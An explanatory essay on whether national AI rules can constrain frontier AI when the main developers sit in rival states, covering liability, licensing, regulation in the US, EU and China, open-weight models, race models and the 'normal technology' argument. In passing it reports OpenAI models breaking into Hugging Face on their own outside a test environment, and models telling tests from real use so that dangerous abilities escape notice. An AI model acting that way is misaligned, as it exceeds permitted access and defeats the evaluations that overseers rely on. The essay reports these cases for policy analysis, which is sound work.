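# Can national AI rules work when the main competitors are rival states?

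## How national AI rules work and what lies outside their reach

Each government regulates artificial intelligence (AI) for its own jurisdiction, meaning the territory, people and firms subject to its laws and courts. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, work mainly in two rival states, the United States and China. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models and China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. The two countries share no regulator, and policymakers disagree about how far national rules can restrain dangerous AI under these conditions.

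By June 2026, Illinois had approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires frontier developers to have outside experts evaluate their models. Lawmakers in California and New York included the same requirement in their own bills but later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois could not enforce its requirement against a company in Hangzhou that trained an equally capable model but had no staff, customers or bank account in the state. If the company's own government didn't require an evaluation either, the company could skip it and save the money and weeks that its American competitors spend. Patients in Illinois could still be harmed if a criminal used the company's model to attack a hospital's computers in Chicago.

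### Liability, licensing and market discipline

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. Fault liability requires the victim to show that the defendant was careless, while strict liability requires only that the defendant caused the harm. Suppose that a firm under strict liability can spend $10 million on safety tests that lower the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The tests save $50 million in expected damages, so a firm that would have to pay in full has good reason to run them. But a firm worth only $500 million can lose no more than that, so its expected saving is $5 million, which is less than the tests cost.

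The incentive shrinks in the same way if the firm keeps its assets in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment, or if victims cannot prove who hurt them. Proof is particularly difficult with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. Courts have begun to settle some of these questions. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court has adopted fault liability for software-based generative AI, and under the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous.

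Licensing requires a firm to get official permission before it starts an activity or sells a product. It changes the firm's behaviour because the firm earns nothing from the product until the permit arrives. China's filing system for public chatbots works much like this. According to a commentary in the trade magazine Compliance Week, the government defines the evidence required, the company assembles it, and the product ships once it passes review. Baidu released its Ernie Bot 16 days after the rules took effect in August 2023, and by April 2025 companies had filed 346 generative AI services.

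Licensing needs a regulator that can refuse permits and has tests good enough to justify a refusal. The tests are a weak point because, as Bengio and colleagues found, models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability may escape notice before release. Regulators also have to decide which models need a permit. Several regimes base this on the amount of computing power used in training, but developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

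Market discipline works without official approval: customers, investors, insurers and lenders avoid a firm whose conduct looks unsafe, or charge it more. But they need to know about the risk, and developers hold most of the relevant information, including problems during development and the results of internal tests. Regulators can lack this information too. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The European Parliament's lead member on AI law complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

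Buyers must also have a reason to care about what they see. A customer who uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures of someone else suffers none of the harm and will not pay extra for a generator that refuses. In such cases, market discipline depends on liability. If victims can sue the developer, its insurer may have to cover the loss and so has a reason to raise the premium. Competition, however, discourages caution, because a developer that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to one that does not.

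### American, European and Chinese rules at the end of 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. State laws fill part of the gap, chiefly by requiring developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These laws set high thresholds for such risks, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The federal government tests models before release under voluntary agreements, but in June 2026 it used an export control directive to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Congress may replace this arrangement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years. A later Senate draft would also override state laws, but in exchange it would create a duty of care for AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe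 models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws that CSIS compared. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU's AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act also binds companies based outside the EU if they supply the European market, which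 lawyers would call a market access condition.

China has no single AI statute. It relies on separate measures, listed in *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must make two filings, one for the algorithm with the central internet regulator and one for the service with its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). These filing rules do not cover research and development, or business uses that do not serve the public. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has included a general clause on monitoring AI risks. Officials are now preparing safety standards that would run from development to deployment but have given no date, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

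All three jurisdictions regulate frontier AI in some form, and competing developers can be under different rules.

### Firms that leave and competitors that were never there

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies often build AI systems in one jurisdiction and deploy them in others, so harm may fall in a country that had no say over how the system was made. Without strong international coordination, they write, countries will find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders, firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules, governments that lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards.

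Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a firm under strict rules moves its headquarters, computers or releases to a place with weaker rules while keeping most of its business. United Nations University's March 2026 essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage* likens this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The usual modern example is the AI agent developer Manus, which moved from China to Singapore. How serious the problem is depends on what a firm would lose by moving. Its staff may refuse to go, and its customers stay where they are. A government can also remove much of the benefit of moving by making compliance a condition of market access, so that a firm that leaves must still follow the same rule to sell to the same customers.

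The other difficulty is foreign rivalry, which would exist even if no company ever moved. The Hangzhou developer in the Illinois example was never under the rule, but its model can still cause harm in Illinois, and its progress can change what American lawmakers are willing to require. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly see AI as a strategic matter and may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow their own developers if they believe other countries are not doing the same. If each government loosens its standards for that reason, the result is a race to the bottom, which game theorists have tried to model. The Trump administration has already justified deregulation by the need to prevail over China in AI.

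The two difficulties call for different evidence and different remedies. Proof that AI companies rarely relocate would answer the worry about arbitrage but not the one about foreign rivalry. A tax on departing companies might keep a laboratory in California but would not affect one in Beijing. A market access condition can affect both kinds of firm if they want the market. The United Nations University essay does not clearly separate the two difficulties when it warns of a race to the bottom and then describes mainly developers who move, because governments can race each other even if no firm relocates.

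### Open-weight models

Some AI products reach a country without any company selling them there. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so they can watch for abuse, cancel accounts and correct faults for everyone at once. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can then copy them, run the model on their own computers and alter it.

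Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues stress that determined users can still find copies saved or posted elsewhere. Users can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and the original developer cannot force anyone to install a correction. Open-weight models also have large benefits. Researchers can examine them closely, poorer countries can adapt them to their languages, and hospitals or firms can use them without sending private data abroad.

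When an open model runs on a citizen's own computer, a national regulator has no provider to fine and no service to block. Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, have become leading suppliers of open models, and at the end of 2025 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Other governments encounter a model only once it is public, but the state where its developer works can intervene just before publication, and China has begun to do so. Export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but would cover the transfer of the underlying technology and its deployment on servers overseas. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews'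 *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

### Why no world regulator can step in

Officials can seize the property of a company that defies an Illinois court, but no one has comparable power over the United States or China. International law binds states mainly through their own consent. A treaty creates duties for the governments that join it, and many treaties let them leave. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but both countries can veto them. International bodies' AI frameworks have so far mostly offered guiding principles. According to the United Nations University essay, a single global regulator is unlikely because governments consider AI too strategically important to give up control of it.

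Governments can still use treaties to promise one another to pass the same rule at home, which each then enforces against its own firms in its own courts. They can agree on verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping their word. They can also reward members or penalize states that stay out, so that each member prefers to comply even though no higher authority can compel it. Scholars call this a self-enforcing agreement. Whether rival states could build one for AI is a separate question from whether they could set up a world regulator.

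Mutual recognition is a looser arrangement, in which one country accepts a safety certificate issued by another so that developers need not pass the same test twice. The United Nations University essay proposes this for AI, together with "governance passports", which are auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. It cites the Basel Accords on banking as a precedent for partial alignment. Mutual recognition would help firms that already comply with a serious regime, but a government with no interest in testing would have little to offer for recognition.

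Bengio and colleagues describe the drawbacks of coordination alongside the case for it. Coordination limits national sovereignty, and negotiations among governments with different values can drag on. It leaves countries less room to fit rules to their own institutions and economies. It also reduces experimentation, which has mattered in the United States. California's governor vetoed a heavier frontier AI bill in 2024, the state passed a lighter one a year later, and Illinois then went further on outside evaluation. A worldwide rule written in 2024 might have locked every country into one of those versions. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves open where coordination is needed and in what form.

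## The case that rivalry between states defeats national rules

People who think rivalry defeats national rules start from an imbalance. When a state slows its own AI developers, it bears all the disadvantages of the delay but removes only the risk from its own firms. If Congress required four months of testing before release, American developers would lose four months of sales and part of their lead over China, while Chinese developers would carry on as before.

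The argument can hold even if neither government is reckless. Both might want everyone to test AI carefully and still refuse to go first. The argument assumes that safety rules slow developers down significantly and that much of the harm crosses borders. Defenders of ordinary governance dispute these assumptions.

American officials already reason this way. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, who wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks added that China obviously would not. But China had issued binding rules on public generative AI services in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order.

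### A game between two states

A simple game shows how two governments can end up with lax rules that neither wants. Each state chooses strict or lax rules for its AI developers without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A is strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
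| State A is lax | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose strict or lax AI rules. If B is strict, A gets 4 from lax rules and 3 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 1 from lax rules and nothing from strict ones. A therefore always does better with lax rules, and B faces the same choice, so both go lax and get 1 each, though both would get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

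Now suppose that being the only lax state is worth 2 instead of 4. If B is strict, A does better by being strict too, because 3 is more than 2. If B is lax, A still prefers to be lax. It is now stable for both states to be strict or for both to be lax, and the outcome depends on trust. If A believes that B will be strict with probability p, strict rules are worth 3p to A on average, while lax rules are worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Strict rules are better when p is above one half. With the original payoffs, lax rules are worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p, so A prefers them however much it trusts B.

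Which game applies therefore depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. The payoff is 4 if the government expects the leader to win lasting military or economic power and keep control of its own systems. It is 2 if the government expects a hurried developer to lose control of its models, or expects rivals to copy any advance within months. The payoff of 0 for a lone strict state is also an assumption. If a state's own rules protected its people from most of the danger, it might get more than 1 against a lax rival and would then have reason to stay strict.

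Two states can both end up with lax rules even if one sees less to gain from racing alone. Suppose A thinks racing alone is worth 4 and B thinks it is worth 2. A will be lax whatever happens, and B, knowing this, will be lax as well. Beijing and Washington may differ in a similar way. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, science and government, rather than aim for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. If Chan is right, Beijing may see less to gain from reaching the frontier alone, but both countries could still end up with lax rules if Washington believes a lead would be decisive.

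### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Real governments and companies can be more or less careful, but the simple game lets them choose only strict or lax. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models degrees of safety in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

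A weaker team can therefore win by cutting corners on safety. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.3. A rival with a capability of 0.9 can score 0.5 by lowering its safety level to 0.4. The rival wins, and the world faces a 60% chance of disaster. Such upsets are more common when µ is small, because a team then gains more by skimping on safety. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race.

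Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e. Lowering safety also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n for n equally placed teams. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Each team's safety level is then its best choice given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), so it rises with more teams and more enmity, and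 falls as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
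| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in the model because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. More competitors can also reduce the risk. With µ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

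The version in which all teams know each other's capability looks most like the present contest, since developers publish their models' scores and outsiders test them. In this version, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader.

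Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator in their model, but one can be added. Suppose there are two teams and the leader's government requires a safety level of 0.5. The second team then wins with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% without the rule to about 70%. If the government requires 0.8 instead, the second team wins with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. The leader loses the race in both cases, which few governments would accept even if the rule made the world safer.

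These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI ends the race, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. They also depend on every team feeling the same enmity towards every other, precautions always slowing a team down, and no team copying another. Actual developers release new models every few months and learn from one another's work, and a developer in second place can cause a lot of harm. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the link between a leader's margin and how cautious it can be doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

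### How far Chinese models are behind

That link makes the gap between American and Chinese models important. The research group Epoch AI found that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 through 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and estimated the gap at about eight months. It used nine sets of problems in computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it estimated each model's ability together with each question's difficulty, as an examiner might for students taking an exam. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing, even though CAISI is part of a rival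 government, because it fixed its choice of tests before seeing any results and used some problems that developers could not have trained on.

Estimates from the summer were lower. In cybersecurity, leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, as quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). Both open models in that comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which one independent ranking placed behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi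 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, which are among the abilities that worry regulators most.

Some analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, a record low, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% by October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend so much on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 33 points behind on abstract puzzles.

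Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Analysts who match it with the next American model above or below will understate or overstate the gap. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends.

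The gap may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for China's progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Chinese developers have also become more efficient. They need to be, because in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

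Apart from Fedasiuk's, most of the 2026 estimates that give the US lead in months put it between four and nine. They compare released models, so they may miss stronger ones that companies keep for internal use. With an eight-month lead, the United States could require a month or two of testing and stay ahead, but if Fedasiuk is right, it would lose its lead by doing so.

### Treaty, deregulation or deterrence

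People who accept this account of the race disagree about what to do. Some want a binding international agreement, because if no state can safely slow down alone, the states must slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues leaned this way in 2013. They suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and raised the possibility of "agreements to allow the teams to move away from the Nash equilibrium". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

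In the two-state game, a treaty works if it makes cheating worth less than 3, for example by cutting a cheater off from chips or trade. It also depends on verification, because the other members must be able to detect cheating. Governments have shown little interest in binding limits. Abiri reports that Washington has rejected a global pause on the grounds that authoritarian competitors would ignore it, while Beijing endorses general principles but resists any framework that might contain its progress. Abiri counts one binding commitment, to meet again, in the declaration that governments signed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley in 2023.

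Advocates of deregulation take the rival's behaviour as given and try to stay ahead. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that year that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri documents companies making the same argument in submissions to the White House. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

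Beijing has also relaxed its rules for the sake of speed, though by less. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance, but kept the security assessments and the controls on political content.

The third group would deter a rival from racing too hard. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a covert cyberattack and in the extreme case with a strike on the data centre. Knowing this, "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already close to this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it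 stable, they want governments to state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent to rival governments.

In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrent with nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and with investment in domestic chip factories to keep a country competitive. But deterrence covers less than a treaty or a safety law. It might stop an attempt to build a dominant superintelligence, but no government would bomb a data centre because a company had skipped a test on an ordinary commercial model. A state also has to recognize a dangerous project in time, and if it misjudges one, it may start the conflict it wanted to prevent.

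### Whether dropping safeguards makes a country safer

Abiri rejects three assumptions behind the argument that removing safeguards makes a country more secure: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

On the first point, Abiri's main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Abiri attributes this rapid convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. CAISI's later estimate of an eight-month gap suggests that the Arena scores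 made the two countries look closer than they were. Eight months is still short compared with how long a published model can stay in use, because nobody can withdraw it.

The evidence that regulation causes little delay is weaker. Abiri notes that a British programme for testing financial products under supervision cut the average time to authorization by 40%, and that the median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. Both examples compare a fast review with a slow one, so they don't show how much sooner a product would arrive with no review. An investor survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation was about digital assets.

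China's experience is more relevant, but it supports both sides. Baidu's Ernie Bot waited about six months for its security assessment, so Chinese firms faced regulatory delays while they were catching up. But six months is also most of the American lead as CAISI measures it. Abiri says most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks once officials had standardized the paperwork, which suggests that the delay depends heavily on how competent the regulator is.

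Abiri disputes the security assumption, arguing that dangerous abilities spread. A country that races without safeguards soon faces others who have the same tools, and it has given up some of its own protection. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, later help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If this is right, racing alone is worth less than 3 in the two-state game, and strict rules in both states can be stable.

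The best reply is that a short lead could be decisive. Abiri concedes that if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, sacrificing safeguards "might prove rational". In the scenario Hendrycks and colleagues describe, superintelligence would speed up every later military invention, and a state that had it alone might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. A follower that copies quickly may still fail to catch up. Chinese developers matched one American model after another between 2023 and 2025, but the United States stayed ahead throughout because its own developers kept improving their models. If AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI, a country that is a few months ahead could widen its lead.

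This reply shows that Abiri has not settled the matter, but it justifies less deregulation than its supporters want. The leader would have to keep control of a system it had built in a hurry and finish before a frightened rival sabotaged the project. The reply also applies only to rules that slow development a lot. Requiring developers to report accidents would barely slow them, and requiring them to protect model weights from theft would help preserve the lead.

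Abiri's objection does not refute the central claim about rivalry. Even if dropping safeguards makes the United States no safer, keeping them does nothing about the risks from a model built in Hangzhou. How much that weakens the case for national rules depends on how much of the danger comes from abroad.

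## The case that ordinary governance suffices because harm stays mostly at home

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments have less reason to loosen their AI rules if their own citizens will suffer most of the resulting accidents. If they are right, Illinois can worry less about the developer in Hangzhou, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to restrain it.

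For harm that does cross borders, optimists also argue that rival states have coordinated before, usually citing aviation safety, the ozone treaty and nuclear arms control. Narayanan and Kapoor write only that international cooperation must play an important role. Their own argument would reduce the need for treaties, to an extent that depends on how much of the harm stays at home.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate the use of AI

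Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. Such technologies can transform a society, but they do it slowly, because an invention has little effect until companies turn it into products and people change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, even if the models improve quickly.

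They think most of the risk arises when somebody deploys a system. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that nobody has noticed yet. The people at risk from these errors were patients in the hospitals that used the tool.

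For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it, although they would still require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information. A medical regulator can set a standard for diagnostic software without deciding how dangerous the underlying model is in general. Regulating use also helps with foreign competitors, because a diagnostic device in a Chicago hospital has to meet the same standard whether it contains a Chinese model or an American one.

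Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly is already old. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, this survey leaves out businesses that use AI through programming interfaces, and some software companies now write very little code by hand. The argument about local harm still holds, since a hospital that adopts a bad tool quickly still harms its own patients. But regulators would have less time to notice the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that very rapid adoption could happen faster than regulators can respond.

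### From races between companies to races between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race each other to the bottom. American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers did so in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a company was, so a careless company saved money while others bore the cost of its accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once the law makes companies bear that cost, through inspections, liability or labelling.

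Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in driverless cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry, Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit, which was notorious for lax safety. A handful of companies in one industry don't prove much, and they also describe social media as a case that went the other way. Social media companies arguably neglected safety, TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. One reason for the slow response is that researchers still disagree about what a social media feed does to its users, whereas investigators can usually trace a crash to a car. Governments may therefore fail to regulate even when all the harm is at home.

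A careless company can leave customers and strangers to bear the harm from an accident, but a government has to answer to many of those people because they are its citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the accidents caused by lax rules on adoption will happen "primarily locally", and they see "no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries".

Narayanan and Kapoor support this argument by comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power. States raced to build the weapons but did not race to build power stations, because people near a badly run reactor bear most of the danger. Public opposition held the industry back in many countries. They think ordinary AI applications resemble power stations in this respect.

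They also point out that American state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, so competition with China had not stopped regulation. But the number of bills is a poor measure of how strict they were, and Congress may still override such laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument only to accidents. They leave out military AI, which they consider a serious concern that needs separate study, and they treat cyberattacks on foreign countries as misuse, for which they propose a different response. They also concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win worldwide. They saw no sign of this in April 2025. In their view, talk of a race between the United States and China was about building models, and neither country was rushing to adopt AI carelessly.

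Chan's account of Beijing's plans to use AI throughout industry and government makes a race to adopt AI easier to imagine. But a government that wants its hospitals to use AI also wants the AI to work, so a push for adoption need not be careless.

### When a government gains from lax rules

A small model shows what the argument about local harm depends on. Suppose that lax rules are worth B to a state, perhaps because its economy grows faster. They also lead to an accident with probability p, and the accident does harm H, so the expected harm is p × H, or pH. A share s of the harm falls on the state's own people, and the government ignores the rest. It will then stay lax when

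B > s × pH

The numbers below are illustrative. Expected harm is 40 in every row, and in the last row the state also expects a prize of 35 for leading the world in AI.

| Share of harm at home (s) | Gain from lax rules | Expected harm at home | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 36 | Regulates |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Stays lax |
| 1 | 10 + 35 = 45 | 40 | Stays lax |

Without the prize, the government changes its mind when s is B divided by pH, or 0.25. In this example, optimists need only a little over a quarter of the harm to stay at home, because the expected harm from accidents is four times what the state gains from lax rules. If safety rules were expensive and accidents mild, the necessary share would be much higher.

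The prize matters more than the location of the harm. For example, the prize is 35 if leadership is worth 350 and lax rules raise the state's chance of winning it by ten percentage points. The state then stays lax even though its own people suffer all the harm. This is the great-power case that Narayanan and Kapoor concede, and it resembles the two-state game when racing alone is worth 4. People who fear rivalry can accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about local harm and still expect lax rules, as long as they believe that governments see a large prize and that safety rules would significantly reduce their chance of winning it.

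A low domestic share of the harm doesn't always lead to lax rules either. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a catastrophe hurt everyone equally, s would be only 0.04. But with an expected harm of 1,000, the American part would still be 40, four times the gain from lax rules. A government that believed this estimate would restrain its own developers even if it didn't care about foreigners.

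Governments may not believe the danger is that large. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. A government that thought the danger ten times smaller would compare a gain of 10 with an expected loss of 4 and keep its rules lax. Two rival governments could make opposite choices solely because their estimates differ.

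### Chernobyl as a test of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear power supports the argument that harm stays mostly at home less well than it first appears to. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive particles. The worst contamination was in what are now Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, but fallout reached much of Europe. Some British hill farmers faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to foreign victims.

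The word "primarily" in the essay allows for some foreign harm, and the Soviet Union did suffer most of the damage from Chernobyl. But the accident still counts against the model, which predicts that a state facing most of the harm will take precautions. Soviet designers knew by 1983 that the reactor's control rods had a dangerous flaw, but had not fixed it by 1986. Soviet citizens could not vote the government out, and Soviet newspapers did not report the flaw. Harm at home restrains a government only if officials learn of the danger in time and have to answer to the people who would suffer.

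Both conditions are uncertain for AI. A government may underestimate p because developers know more than regulators. China's leaders do not face competitive elections. They still regulate public chatbots, but partly to control political content, so the harms that worry them most may differ from those that worry Illinois lawmakers.

Public opposition to nuclear power also crossed borders after the Chernobyl accident. Italians voted to curb nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its reactors by 1990. But Chernobyl's undamaged reactors went back into service, and the last one ran until 2000. A country that suffers from a foreign accident may tighten its own rules and still have no influence over the foreign plant.

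Chernobyl does give some support to the optimists' second argument. Five months after the explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires states to warn one another quickly of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Governments give up little by sharing such warnings, and the convention did not regulate how they built their reactors.

### Cyberattacks that use other countries' models

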